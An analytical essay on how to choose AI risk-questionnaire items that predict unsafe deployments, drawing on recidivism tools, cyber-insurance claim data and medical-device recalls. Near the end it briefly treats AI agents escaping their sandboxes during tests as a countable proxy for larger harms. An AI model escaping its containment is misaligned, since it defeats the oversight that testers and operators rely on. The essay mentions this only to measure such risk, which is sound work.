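American courts have used a program called COMPAS on more than a million people since 1998 to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared its predictions for defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether police arrested them again within two years. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time. A simple formula that used only a defendant's age and number of prior convictions did about as well. Dressel and Farid said COMPAS used 137 features, so the result seemed to show that nearly all of them were useless.

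equivant, the company that makes COMPAS, disputed this. According to its *Official Response to Science Advances*, the risk score has only six inputs, and most of the 137 items record a person's needs. If so, Dressel and Farid compared two inputs with six, which is much less striking. Their result would still count against the extra inputs, but it would not be evidence about the other 131 items, because the score doesn't use them. However, equivant doesn't explain whether an input can combine several answers, so the score may depend on more than six answers.

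The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had built and tested their formula on the same data, which can make a formula look better than it is. That concern is fair for any new scale, but a formula with two inputs is unlikely to fit chance patterns in a large data set. A more serious limit is that all the defendants came from one county.

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues, who have no ties to COMPAS, agree in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that few of the changeable facts COMPAS collects affect its overall risk score. They argue that such facts, like drug problems or unemployment, still matter because probation officers can use them to choose treatment or job training. An AI questionnaire may likewise ask whom to call when the system fails. The answer is useful even if it predicts nothing, but it shouldn't count toward the supplier's safety score.

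Age and prior convictions are also facts that a court can look up, but no official record confirms a vendor's "yes" to "Do you test for bias?" The COMPAS comparison therefore supports short forms that collect checkable facts much more strongly than short forms that collect assertions.

Long forms also give people more chances to make mistakes. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* makes this criticism of COMPAS and cites people who got incorrect scores because of mistakes in their criminal records. If staff got 1% of entries wrong, about three quarters of 137-item forms would contain at least one mistake, compared with 6% of six-item forms. Most of those mistakes would not change the score if equivant is right about the six inputs. A mistake about someone's criminal record would also affect the result of the two-fact formula.

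### When more information helps

Dressel and Farid had also asked 400 people online to predict who would reoffend, using short descriptions of the defendants. On average they were right 62% of the time, almost as often as COMPAS. Holsinger and colleagues objected that the task was too easy. The descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right, which judges almost never do.

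*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) tested both objections with 645 people, who made 50 predictions each. Only some participants got feedback. In two of the four data sets, some participants read five facts about each person, and others read the same five plus ten more, on subjects such as education, work and drug use. All 15 facts were relevant to risk.

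The table shows how well the participants without feedback ranked people by risk when they had all 15 facts. It gives the share of all reoffenders who appeared in the riskier half of the list. A random order would put 50% of them there.

| Method of ranking | Group in which 9% reoffended | Group in which 29% reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 58% | 57% |
| LSI-R, an established risk questionnaire | 74% | 62% |
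| New statistical model | 80% | 66% |

With only five facts, participants did about as well as the questionnaire and the model. The ten extra facts improved the model's ranking but made little or no difference to the participants'. The longer description contained more information about risk, but participants didn't manage to use it. Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, had made a similar point about the original experiment in Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), saying that non-experts can compete with software "when you tell people to focus on the right things".

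Adding ten good questions may therefore not improve a buyer's assessment if a reviewer reads the answers and forms an impression, but it may help if a well-tested formula combines them. The experiment is not evidence that extra facts make judgments worse, but Lin and colleagues added only relevant facts. Vendors' answers also contain many irrelevant facts, the kind that diluted auditors' judgments.

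The experiment also shows that a simple accuracy figure can mislead when the outcome is rare. In one data set, police arrested only 11% of defendants for a violent crime within two years. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been just as accurate. Participants without feedback were right only 60% of the time, because they overestimated the risk even though the researchers had told them how rare violent reoffending was.

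The benefit of the ten extra facts appeared only in the ranking, so it was also missed when predictions were judged by accuracy. Hardly anyone in the two data sets had an estimated risk above 50%, so the best yes/no prediction was nearly always "no", however many facts the model had. Serious incidents are presumably rare among AI systems too, so counting only correct yes/no predictions could make most of a questionnaire look useless when it wasn't.

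### Questions drawn at random

In *A Coffee Can, factor analysis, and prediction of antisocial behavior*, Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005) pooled the items from four established instruments for assessing offenders, including the LSI-R and a psychopathy checklist, and made new scales from items drawn at random. The random scales predicted antisocial behavior about as well as the originals, which suggests that the particular choice of questions on each instrument added little to its predictions.

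The designers of the four instruments had chosen items they had reason to link with crime or violence, so even a random draw produced a set of plausible predictors. Nobody has screened the questions on AI forms this way, so a random sample of them might predict incidents well, badly or not at all.

The items also need to measure much the same thing. Someone with a long criminal record will probably score high on most scales, whichever items a researcher draws. An AI vendor may protect personal data very well but never have tested its product on older patients, so a random set of questions could easily miss the one serious flaw. Kroner and colleagues' result is good evidence that designers of similar scales can overestimate how much their choice of items matters, but not that an AI form can safely drop questions about hazards at random.

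Researchers in this much older field still disagree about which items to include. Holsinger and colleagues list attitudes that favour crime and a lack of law-abiding friends among the factors that correlate with offending. Karp (2023), in *What Even Is a Criminal Attitude?*, calls the use of beliefs, friendships and family relationships "empirically unsound" and argues that it also raises constitutional problems. A weak correlation would fit both positions, because an item can correlate with offending and still add nothing once the assessor knows a person's age and record.

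### Security questionnaires and insurance claims

Insurers and brokers, unlike AI buyers, have companies' answers as well as their later claims. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, has clients complete a security self-assessment with hundreds of questions. Its 2023 paper *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* compared the answers with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It counted both paid claims and reports of incidents that caused no insured loss, and 9.6% of organisations had at least one of these.

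The analysts calculated the ratio of event rates, "no" to "yes", for each question. These are some of the results.

| Security practice | Organisations answering "yes" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that automatically enforce secure settings ("hardening") | 96% | 5.58 |
| Central control of administrator rights on staff computers | 35% | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on computers | 82% | 2.23 |
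| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 24% | 2.19 |
| Fake phishing emails to test staff at least once a year | 89% | 1.76 |
| Multi-factor login for all remote access | not given | 1.25 |
| Multi-factor login for all administrators | not given | 0.85 |
| Multi-factor login for the most sensitive data | not given | 0.84 |

The strongest predictor was a question to which nearly everyone answered "yes". By the information formula from item response theory, such a question does little to separate organisations, so the result is a reason for caution about deleting items just because most answers are the same. But the result depends on very few organisations. If the percentages all describe the same group, 40 out of every 1,000 organisations lacked hardening tools, and about 18 of those 40 had an event. The result was also the strongest among a great many questions, so luck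 probably contributed to it.

Even if the ratio of 5.58 is exactly right, the hardening question misses most incidents. Of the 96 events the same 1,000 organisations would have had, 78 would have happened to organisations that answered "yes". For the question on fixing flaws within seven days, about 84 of the 96 events would have happened to organisations that answered "no", but an insurer that rejected all of those organisations would turn away 760 customers. A buyer who can investigate only a few suppliers would learn more from the hardening question, while a buyer who wants to miss as few incidents as possible would prefer the question about fixing flaws.

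#### The weak result for multi-factor login

Organisations that required multi-factor login (a code or device as well as a password) for administrators had slightly more events than those that didn't, a difference that Marsh McLennan treats as no discernible effect. Organisations that answered "yes" to all three login questions did better, with a ratio of 1.44.

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, reviewed 18 studies that linked security measures to real incidents. In one of them, on Microsoft accounts, multi-factor login cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of this benefit disappears when an organisation adopts multi-factor login inconsistently, and that the broker's large clients may face more skilled attackers. They conclude that how an organisation runs a safeguard matters more than whether it has one. A yes/no question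 about whether an organisation has a safeguard can therefore be nearly useless, even if the safeguard is very effective.

The organisations that answered "yes" may also have differed in other ways. Marsh McLennan analysed each question separately and did not adjust for an organisation's size or its other safeguards. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK* that simple statistics of this kind produce spurious results. Woods and Seymour give an example from ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand money. Among the victims in one study, 69% of those with multi-factor login paid the ransom, compared with 81% of the rest. Multi-factor login can't recover locked data, so the companies that used it were probably better prepared in general.

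A supplier's size alone can predict problems better than a long list of its safeguards. In another study that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the number of internet addresses and domains that a web-hosting company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse on its network. Adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. Similarly, the number of people who use an AI system might predict incidents better than forty answers about governance. The governance questions could still be useful, because a supplier can improve its safeguards but can't reasonably be expected to reduce its number of customers. Anyone testing how well those questions predict incidents would need to control for size first.

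#### Signals that fade

More recent figures suggest that a question no longer distinguishes between organisations once nearly all of them can answer "yes". Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that adoption of multi-factor login among Marsh McLennan's respondents was approaching 90% to 100%, and that use of software that monitors computers for attacks had risen from 82% to 91% in two years. The share with a target for fixing critical flaws rose from 53% to 89%. Some of that last increase may be due to a change in the question, because the 53% in the earlier study included only organisations that aimed to fix them within seven days.

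Marsh has since asked more about how thoroughly organisations use each safeguard. *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers with monitoring software was associated with a further 10% drop in the likelihood of a breach. Login methods that resist phishing were associated with a 9% lower likelihood than other multi-factor methods, and regular practice drills with a 13% lower likelihood of a serious event. Such questions are more useful than asking only whether a safeguard is in place, but the effects are small. Organisations without regular drills were about 1.15 times as likely to have a serious event as those with them, so most of the organisations that had one could have held drills. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that the quality of staff training predicted outcomes better than the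 number of sessions.

Insurers help weaken these signals by acting on them. In slides for American insurance regulators, published in NAIC's *Cybersecurity (H) Working Group* (2024), Woods and Seymour point out that once an insurer finds a predictor, it avoids the customers who do badly on it or makes them fix the problem. The remaining customers then look alike on that question. Something similar may have happened with multi-factor login, which insurers were already demanding. If every hospital started requiring the same AI test result, that result would soon no longer help tell suppliers apart, even if the requirement had made all of them safer.

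#### Who paid for the evidence

Almost everyone who publishes these figures sells something related to them. Marsh McLennan advises clients on security and on getting insurance, and uses the results in its own model of losses. Woods and Seymour both hold posts at Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' networks from outside. In their slides, they list two problems with questionnaires: asking too many questions hurts sales, and self-reported answers are unreliable. The second problem is a good reason to prefer scans, but Coalition would benefit from that conclusion even if it were false. Scans also miss most of what happens inside a company, as Woods and Seymour acknowledge in their review.

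Commercial interest doesn't explain all the findings. Hardening systems and fixing flaws promptly did better than other measures in the review, and a company's own staff can do much of that work without buying a new product. Marsh McLennan's top-ranked safeguard was also not among the three that most insurers emphasised at the time.

At-Bay, another insurer, reports in its *InsurSec Report 2026* (2026) that 60% of the victims of one ransomware group had leading software for detecting attacks on their computers. The only victims that escaped full encryption of their data also had people monitoring the software around the clock. At-Bay sells this monitoring service, so its findings need more caution.

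We can't judge the software from the 60% figure without knowing what share of all customers had it. If 60% did, customers with the software were as likely to become victims as those without it. If 90% did, customers without it were six times as likely to become victims. Likewise, finding that most of the failed systems in AI incident reports had a model card would not show that model cards are useless.

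### Recalls of AI medical devices

The closest thing to an outcome study for AI covers medical devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum in 2025, examined 950 devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised. Sixty devices had 182 recalls between them, most often because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were more common among devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (tests of how well a device works on patients or their data).

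"Has the maker validated its device?" is close to an ideal evidence question because it is a single item and the answer is related to later failure. The result fits the view that a few such questions could be more useful than a long list of assertions, though the study didn't compare validation with any other question.

The link may not be causal. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. They may have launched more hastily, or they may have sold more units and so had more customers to notice faults. Devices also differ in how long they have been on the market and in what can go wrong with them. The 182 recalls come from only 60 devices, so they are weaker evidence than 182 independent cases would be. A recall can also be a good sign, because companies that look for faults are likely to find more of them.

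### Obstacles to a study of AI questionnaires

No known study has linked answers on an AI risk questionnaire, or the completeness of a model card or system card, to later incidents, so nobody can say which questions on Canada's form or in Australia's question bank predict harm. The studies of crime and hacking suggest how to find out and what would go wrong in the attempt.

The most basic problem is that serious outcomes are rare. Suppose a regulator has answers for 500 AI deployments, and 1% of them, or five, cause a serious incident. Suppose also that a fifth of suppliers answer "no" to any given question, whether or not their systems are safe. Each question then has about a 6% chance of getting a "no" from at least three of the five suppliers whose systems caused incidents, which would make it look like a strong predictor. On a form with 106 such questions, about six would look predictive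 by chance. A longer form therefore needs more incidents, or a second set of deployments on which to check the questions that seemed predictive.

Unreported incidents can reverse a result. Suppose suppliers who monitor their systems have incidents 5% of the time and notice 80% of them, while suppliers who don't monitor have incidents 10% of the time and notice 30%. The records will show incidents at 4% of the suppliers that monitor and 3% of those that don't, so monitoring will appear to increase incidents even though it halves them. Arrest records have a similar weakness. Holsinger and colleagues quote Dressel and Farid's caution that black people in the United States are almost four times as likely as white people to be arrested for drug offences, so a new arrest partly measures whom the police are watching.

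Buyers also ask more questions about systems that worry them. A hospital might send 20 questions to the supplier of a scheduling tool and 200 to the supplier of a tool that recommends drug doses. The systems with longer forms would probably have more incidents, even if the forms prevented some. Comparing the forms buyers now use would therefore make length look harmful. Correcting for that would require assigning form lengths at random or having a very good measure of how risky each system was to begin with.

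Crime and hacking are also imperfect stand-ins for AI failures. The best predictors of reoffending describe a person's past, and a newly released AI system has little history. Hackers look for weak companies, which helps explain why unrepaired flaws predict claims, but an AI system can give wrong results for one group of patients without anyone attacking it. A developer can also replace the model behind a product overnight, whereas a person's convictions stay on the record. The supplier's answers would then describe the old system, and a study would be comparing them with incidents involving the new one.

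## How to choose questions that separate safe from unsafe deployments

A regulator, an insurer or a group of buyers can avoid some of these problems by planning how it will test the questions before it sends out the form. It first writes down what will count as an unsafe deployment. After collecting the answers, it waits to see which deployments turn out unsafe and measures how well each question separated them from the rest. It then drops the questions that add nothing to the ones it has kept, tries the shorter form on new deployments, and repeats the process as systems and suppliers change.

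### Fixing the outcome first

If analysts define "unsafe" last, they can pick whichever outcome the form happens to predict. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) found that organisations define, classify and report AI incidents inconsistently, so analysts have no standard definition to borrow. A group of hospitals might call a deployment unsafe if, within 12 months, it exposes patients' data, contributes to an injury that needs treatment, or fails an independent test chosen in advance. The test helps with unreported incidents because the group can run it on every system, whether or not the supplier looks for faults.

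Suppliers have to answer before anyone knows the outcome, since people describe their safeguards differently after an incident. The group should also record which version of the system each answer describes. A supplier that replaces the model answers again, and the new version counts as a new deployment.

### A status question and an evidence question

Suppose the hospitals have answers on 1,000 deployments, of which 50 turn out unsafe. Question A, a status question, asks "Do you have a process for managing AI risks?" Suppliers answer "no" for 5% of the unsafe deployments and 2% of the safe ones. Question B asks for a dated test of the current version on patients like the hospital's own. Suppliers fail it if they have no such test or the result is poor, which happens for 70% of the unsafe deployments and 20% of the safe ones.

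The likelihood ratio of a bad answer is its share among unsafe deployments divided by its share among safe ones.

| | Question A | Question B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers among the 50 unsafe deployments | 2.5 on average | 35 |
| Bad answers among the 950 safe deployments | 19 | 190 |
| Likelihood ratio of a bad answer | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Chance of being unsafe after a bad answer | 12% | 16% |
| Chance of being unsafe after a good answer | 4.9% | 1.9% |
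| Share of unsafe deployments caught | 5% | 70% |
| Information gained | 0.001 bits | 0.039 bits |

Question A misses 95% of the unsafe deployments because hardly anyone gives the bad answer to it. The two questions look similar if we compare only their likelihood ratios. A medical guide, *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies*, treats a ratio between 2 and 5 as a small increase in the likelihood of disease and only a ratio above 10 as a large one.

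The last row of the table combines how telling an answer is with how often it comes up. If *p* is the chance that a deployment is unsafe, the uncertainty about it, in bits, is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Before anyone answers, *p* is 5% and *H* is 0.286. The information gained from a question is the average drop in *H* across good and bad answers. This differs from item information in item response theory, which concerns a position on a scale rather than the outcome. Question B removes about 14% of the uncertainty and question A removes about 0.4%, so matching B would take at least 36 questions like A.

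Even failing B is a poor reason to reject a supplier, because 190 of the 225 deployments that fail it are safe. B is more useful for choosing which deployments to inspect. If a thorough inspection takes two days, inspecting those 225 takes 450 days and covers 35 of the 50 unsafe deployments. Inspecting all 1,000 would take 2,000 days.

### Likelihood ratios from real systems

Real data on AI medical devices give weaker likelihood ratios than the one invented for B. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which manufacturers had recalled, and reports counts detailed enough to calculate the ratios.

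| Fact about the device | Recalled devices | Other devices | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clinical performance study | 40% | 23% | 1.7 |
| No development study | 98% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Software combined with a physical device | 67% | 24% | 2.8 |
| Problem reports in both of two safety databases | 19% | 1% | 20 |

A development study tests the algorithm while its makers are still designing and training it. Nearly all the devices lacked one, so its absence does little to separate safe devices from unsafe ones. The lack of a clinical study was a stronger sign of risk, but a weaker one than the inclusion of hardware, which has more parts that can break.

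The ratio of 20 is less useful than it looks. Ren and colleagues counted notices up to the end of their study period, and one of the databases holds manufacturers' notices about corrective action. Some of these may describe the same failure as the recall, and a hospital choosing a new device wouldn't have had them.

The 1.7 for clinical studies is based on only 43 recalls, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.1 to 2.5. After adjusting for other features, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The margins of error for those two estimates overlap almost entirely. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) found a stronger link, with the odds of a recall 2.8 times as high for devices without validation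 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Both teams used much the same official list of devices, so their results are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

A striking percentage can also turn out to be less informative when compared with the rate in another group. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls on their AI. But according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), only 40% of all the organisations in the study used such controls, and 21% had an AI-related incident. If these figures all describe the same controls, about 52% of the organisations without an AI incident also lacked them, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.8.

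The good answer, that access controls are in place, would be much more informative. On the same figures, an organisation with access controls had about a 4% chance of an AI incident, compared with 32% for one without. But the organisations described their controls after the breach, when it is hard to call them "proper". All of them had also had a breach of some kind, and Emerging Europe points out that they weren't a statistical sample and that IBM sells products the findings favour.

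### Dropping questions that repeat others

Suppose the hospitals add question C, which asks for the log of everyone who opened patients' data last month. It performs exactly like B and is independent of it, meaning that among unsafe deployments, and separately among safe ones, failing B doesn't make failing C any more likely. The two ratios can then be multiplied, as doctors do with a series of medical tests (*Likelihood ratios* gives the same rule):

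odds after failing both = 1/19 × 3.5 × 3.5 ≈ 0.64

That is a 39% chance of being unsafe, compared with 16% after failing B alone. A deployment that passes both has only a 0.7% chance of being unsafe.

If question C only rewords question B, failing both leaves the chance that a deployment is unsafe at 16%. Most real pairs of questions overlap only partly. If 90% of the unsafe deployments that failed B also fail C, and 60% of the safe ones that failed B do too, the chance rises only to 22%. Analysts therefore need to measure C's failure rates separately among deployments that failed B and those that passed it.

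Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, proposes keeping a new field only if it improves the prediction score by more than one standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation. The score is the probability that a random unsafe case is rated riskier than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. The rule was written for records of how professionals use AI advice, but it suits questionnaires too.

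Question B alone scores 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.03 given 50 unsafe deployments. Adding A raises the score to 0.756 and adding C raises it to 0.845, so the hospitals would keep C and drop A. Tempest-Walters also sets aside a fifth of the cases until the form is final, because repeated adjustments can fit the form to chance patterns in the cases. For the hospitals, that fifth would contain only about ten unsafe deployments, so they would do better to test the final form on next year's deployments. Tempest-Walters has not yet tested this plan against outcomes.

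### How many unsafe deployments it takes

With 50 unsafe deployments, the 95% confidence interval for B's likelihood ratio is about 2.8 to 4.4. For A it is about 0.7 to 9, so A could be useless or quite good. A's ratio is 2 if two unsafe suppliers answer "no" and 3 if three do.

A small pilot could easily lead an analyst to choose the wrong question. If five of 100 deployments are unsafe, there is a 16% chance that B catches two or fewer of them. There is a 23% chance that at least one of the five suppliers answers "no" to A, which would make A's ratio look like about 10. The analyst might then keep A and drop B.

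According to *Methodological Challenges in Predicting Periprosthetic Joint Infection Treatment Outcomes*, medical statisticians' most common rule of thumb for sample size requires at least ten patients with the outcome for every predictor that researchers consider, including those they later discard. Some statisticians want up to 50 per predictor. At ten per question, 50 unsafe deployments are enough to test five questions. Testing all 106 questions on Canada's form would take 1,060 unsafe deployments, or about 21,000 deployments in total if 5% are unsafe.

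Testing the chosen questions on new cases takes at least 100 more bad outcomes, and ideally 200. *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* (Collins, Ogundimu and Altman, 2015) found these numbers by drawing repeated samples from a large data set. *External validation of clinical prediction models* found that simulating the planned study gives a more reliable sample size than fixed rules like this one. Either way, a single hospital will never have enough cases. Hospitals would have to pool their records or rely on an insurer or regulator that sees many suppliers, and someone would have to cut the list to a handful of candidate questions before the data arrive.

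### Choosing questions without outcome data

As a substitute, the hospitals could make 40 copies of a system they control and plant a known fault in half of them, such as unencrypted logs or poor accuracy for older patients. Teams that don't know which copies are faulty would then fill in the form. If a question gets a bad answer for 15 of the 20 faulty copies and three of the 20 sound ones, its likelihood ratio is 5. The hospitals could also randomly assign half the teams a long form and half a short one, to run the missing experiment on length.

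Planted faults include only the kinds that the designers already know about, and the teams don't risk losing a sale by reporting them. A question that helps an honest team find faults in this exercise could therefore still get false answers from vendors.

Independent tests of a sample come closer to real conditions. Suppose the hospitals can run 200 tests. If they test 100 of the 225 deployments that failed B and 100 of the 775 that passed, they should find about 16 unsafe systems in the first group and two in the second, compared with ten in a random 200. Scaling each group up to its full size gives roughly 35 and 15, the true figures, though the 15 is very uncertain because it is based on about two systems. If the hospitals tested only the deployments that failed B, B would wrongly appear to catch every unsafe system.

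Having experts rank the questions takes the least effort but is the least reliable method. Audit professionals disagreed about many of the red flags for fraud, and the security measure that best predicted insurance claims was not among the three that most insurers emphasised. Experts who rate questions by importance will also favour questions on important subjects, even those that every supplier answers the same way. It would be better to ask them what share of unsafe deployments, and what share of safe ones, they expect to fail each question. The hospitals can check those predictions once the outcomes are known and give more weight to the experts who predicted well.

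### Branches, knock-outs and random checks

In a questionnaire with a short core and branches, every supplier answers the same few questions, and only those whose answers call for follow-up get more. A mistake at the start can send a supplier down the wrong branch. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of one large company classify AI systems with a branching tool based on the EU's AI Act. Of the 67 who used it unobserved, 21 had difficulty with particular questions. In an earlier trial with the other 11, several people answered a question about a system's intended use by imagining how somebody might misuse it, and often misclassified the system as a result.

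If a tenth of unsafe suppliers wrongly skipped B in this way, B would catch 63% of the unsafe deployments instead of 70%. The first questions should therefore be about plain facts that an assessor can check, such as whether the system handles patients' records. People in Schnitzer and colleagues' study opened definitions and worked examples more often than any other help.

In an adaptive form, software chooses each question based on the answers so far. Silva, Teixeira and Lima (2026), in *AI in Insurance*, tested this on 85 fictional life insurance applicants. A fixed form had 30 questions, and its risk scores correlated at 0.9 with the applicants' true scores. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, the adaptive form averaged about 15 questions and the correlation was 0.7. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, it averaged about nine questions and the correlation was 0.4. The main problem was that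 the adaptive forms seldom covered family history, where many applicants had risks.

The comparison favoured the fixed form because the "true" score was the total over every question in the bank. Silva and colleagues also didn't test a fixed form of 15 questions, so some of the loss may have come from asking fewer questions rather than from letting software choose them. Newer models would probably choose better questions, but the study's software was told to stop when it predicted no further risky answers, and any model following that rule will miss the flaws it doesn't predict. A safer design would ask everyone at least one question about every serious hazard and let software choose only the follow-ups.

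Some answers should be enough to reject a deployment, however good the rest are. *Tackling ransomware*, by the insurance broker Aon, uses "red flags" to mean missing security controls so critical that they may affect whether a company can get insurance. A points total can hide such gaps. When Huang and colleagues gave top marks to a selected group of safeguards in one open-source project, its overall attack score fell from 324 to 266, but the worst attack stayed just as feasible because other essential safeguards were still missing.

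Question B would make a bad knock-out because it would exclude 190 safe deployments to stop 35 unsafe ones. Excluding only suppliers that fail both B and C would rule out 38 safe deployments and stop about 25 unsafe ones, a trade-off some buyers might accept. Knock-outs make most sense for conditions a buyer would refuse however likely the deployment was to be safe, such as an agent that can make unlimited payments without approval.

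Random verification works with any of these designs, but it is much less likely to catch a single false answer on a longer form. If the buyer checks five answers at random, a supplier that lies only once, about the flaw that matters, has a 25% chance of getting caught on a 20-item form and a 2.5% chance on a 200-item form. Length makes little difference if the supplier answers 10% of the questions falsely. The buyer then has a 45% chance of finding at least one false answer on the short form and a 41% chance on the long one.

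To deter that supplier, the penalty has to be more than three times the gain from lying on the short form, and more than 39 times the gain on the long one. Few contracts have penalties that large. A buyer should therefore check every knock-out answer and a random selection of the others. Somebody independent should repeat the tests, as technicians did with some of the pollution readings in Gujarat.

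### Candidate questions for AI deployments

The requests below are hypotheses. No known study has measured how well any of them separates safe from unsafe AI deployments.

| Ask the supplier for | Why unsafe deployments might fail more often |
|---|---|
| The latest safety test of the exact version in use, with its date and raw results | A supplier that changed the model without retesting it won't have one |
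| Error rates for each group of people the buyer serves, with the number of cases | A good average can hide failures in one group |
| A list, exported from the system's settings, of everything it can do without a person's approval | Needless permissions let an agent do more damage, and a team that can't produce the list may not know about them |
| Every person, program and service exempt from the usual access rules | Attackers can use an exemption that a general "yes" conceals |
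| The log of the last time someone switched the system off or restored an older version, including drills | A team that has never tried may discover during an incident that it can't |
| The last five faults found in use, with the dates of discovery and repair | A supplier with many users and no recorded faults probably isn't looking |
| The system's raw outputs on 20 cases that the buyer has just chosen | The supplier has had no chance to prepare for them |

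The request for exemptions follows advice from the security consultancy Pen Test Partners. Its *Rethinking cyber insurance questions to find real risk* (2025) criticizes a form that still asked whether a company had antivirus software and firewalls, which practically every business still operating has, and recommends asking about the exceptions.

Several of the requests also match changes that organisations make after AI systems fail. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts these changes into categories that include access management, monitoring after release and releasing a system in stages. Labels for these categories had chance-corrected agreement of 0.87 to 0.94, compared with 0.61 for assessments of social impact, which suggests that assessors could score questions on access and monitoring fairly consistently. But organisations that never had an incident may lack the same safeguards,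 so although the categories are a source of ideas for questions, they aren't evidence that the questions separate safe deployments from unsafe ones.

For the last request, the buyer should give the system real tasks rather than ask the AI model how it would behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a model's answers are not valid evidence of what an agent built on it will do.

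Some of these ideas may well fail. The fault log could penalise suppliers that monitor carefully, and the shutdown log might reflect a company's size rather than its system's safety. The buyer has to write down what will count as a bad answer before collecting any. If each of the seven requests needs ten bad outcomes, comparing them all would take 70 unsafe deployments, or about 1,400 deployments in total if 5% are unsafe.

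### Hazards with no past cases

Selecting questions by their past performance will remove those about disasters that haven't happened yet, because calculating a question's likelihood ratio requires at least one case. But if none of 1,000 deployments has caused a certain kind of disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 1,000.

Such a question can still be worth its cost. Suppose answering it takes €500 of work per deployment, and it concerns a disaster that would strike one deployment in 100,000 and do €1 billion of damage. If asking it prevents a tenth of those disasters, it avoids an average of €1,000 of damage per deployment. But if the disaster would strike only one deployment in a million, it avoids only €100 and isn't worth asking. Buyers can't determine from past data which rate is right, so anyone can invent a rate that justifies keeping a favourite question,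 and the form will grow back to 200 items.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) provides a workbook in which assessors write out each scenario and record the threat model, assumptions, calculations and uncertainties behind their estimate. Other people can then challenge the reasoning, though a well-documented guess may still be wrong. A buyer could reserve a few questions on the form for such scenarios and require each question to state its scenario and the answer that would stop the deployment. If no answer would stop it, the question belongs on a checklist that developers use while designing the system, where a long list can remind them of hazards and nobody has to score it.

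Milder events can sometimes serve as a proxy for disasters. For example, an agent that escapes its sandbox during a test has harmed nobody, but such escapes happen often enough that we can count them. This works only if the systems that have small escapes are also the ones likely to cause large harm.

### Questions that suppliers learn to pass

Suppliers can easily memorise a short form. Suppose that after two years they know how to satisfy question B, so the share of unsafe deployments that fail it has fallen from 70% to 30%, and only 10% of safe ones now fail it. An analyst who tracks only the likelihood ratio would miss the drop in unsafe deployments caught, because the ratio has barely changed, from 3.5 to 3.0.

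Answers can improve because suppliers are gaming the question, but some suppliers will have run the test and fixed what it found, which is what the buyer wanted. The number of unsafe deployments helps distinguish the two. If it stays at 50 in every 1,000, suppliers have mostly learned to pass. If it falls to 25, the question may have done some good, even though it now predicts less.

Long forms don't solve this problem, since a supplier with a library of approved answers can satisfy 300 status questions as easily as 20. With a short form, suppliers may put all their effort into the few things it covers, which is the risk Holmstrom and Milgrom describe. A buyer could counter that by drawing some of its questions at random from a bank of perhaps 60 evidence questions. Suppliers would then have to prepare for all 60 but answer only a few.

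Rotation also has drawbacks. Suppliers that answer different questions are harder to compare, so the buyer needs to keep part of the form fixed. Small suppliers would still have to prepare evidence they may never use, and suppliers can tell one another what a buyer asked. Each question in the bank also gets fewer answers, so measuring its likelihood ratio takes longer. The delay is a serious problem when outcomes take a year to arrive and a supplier may have replaced its model several times by then.
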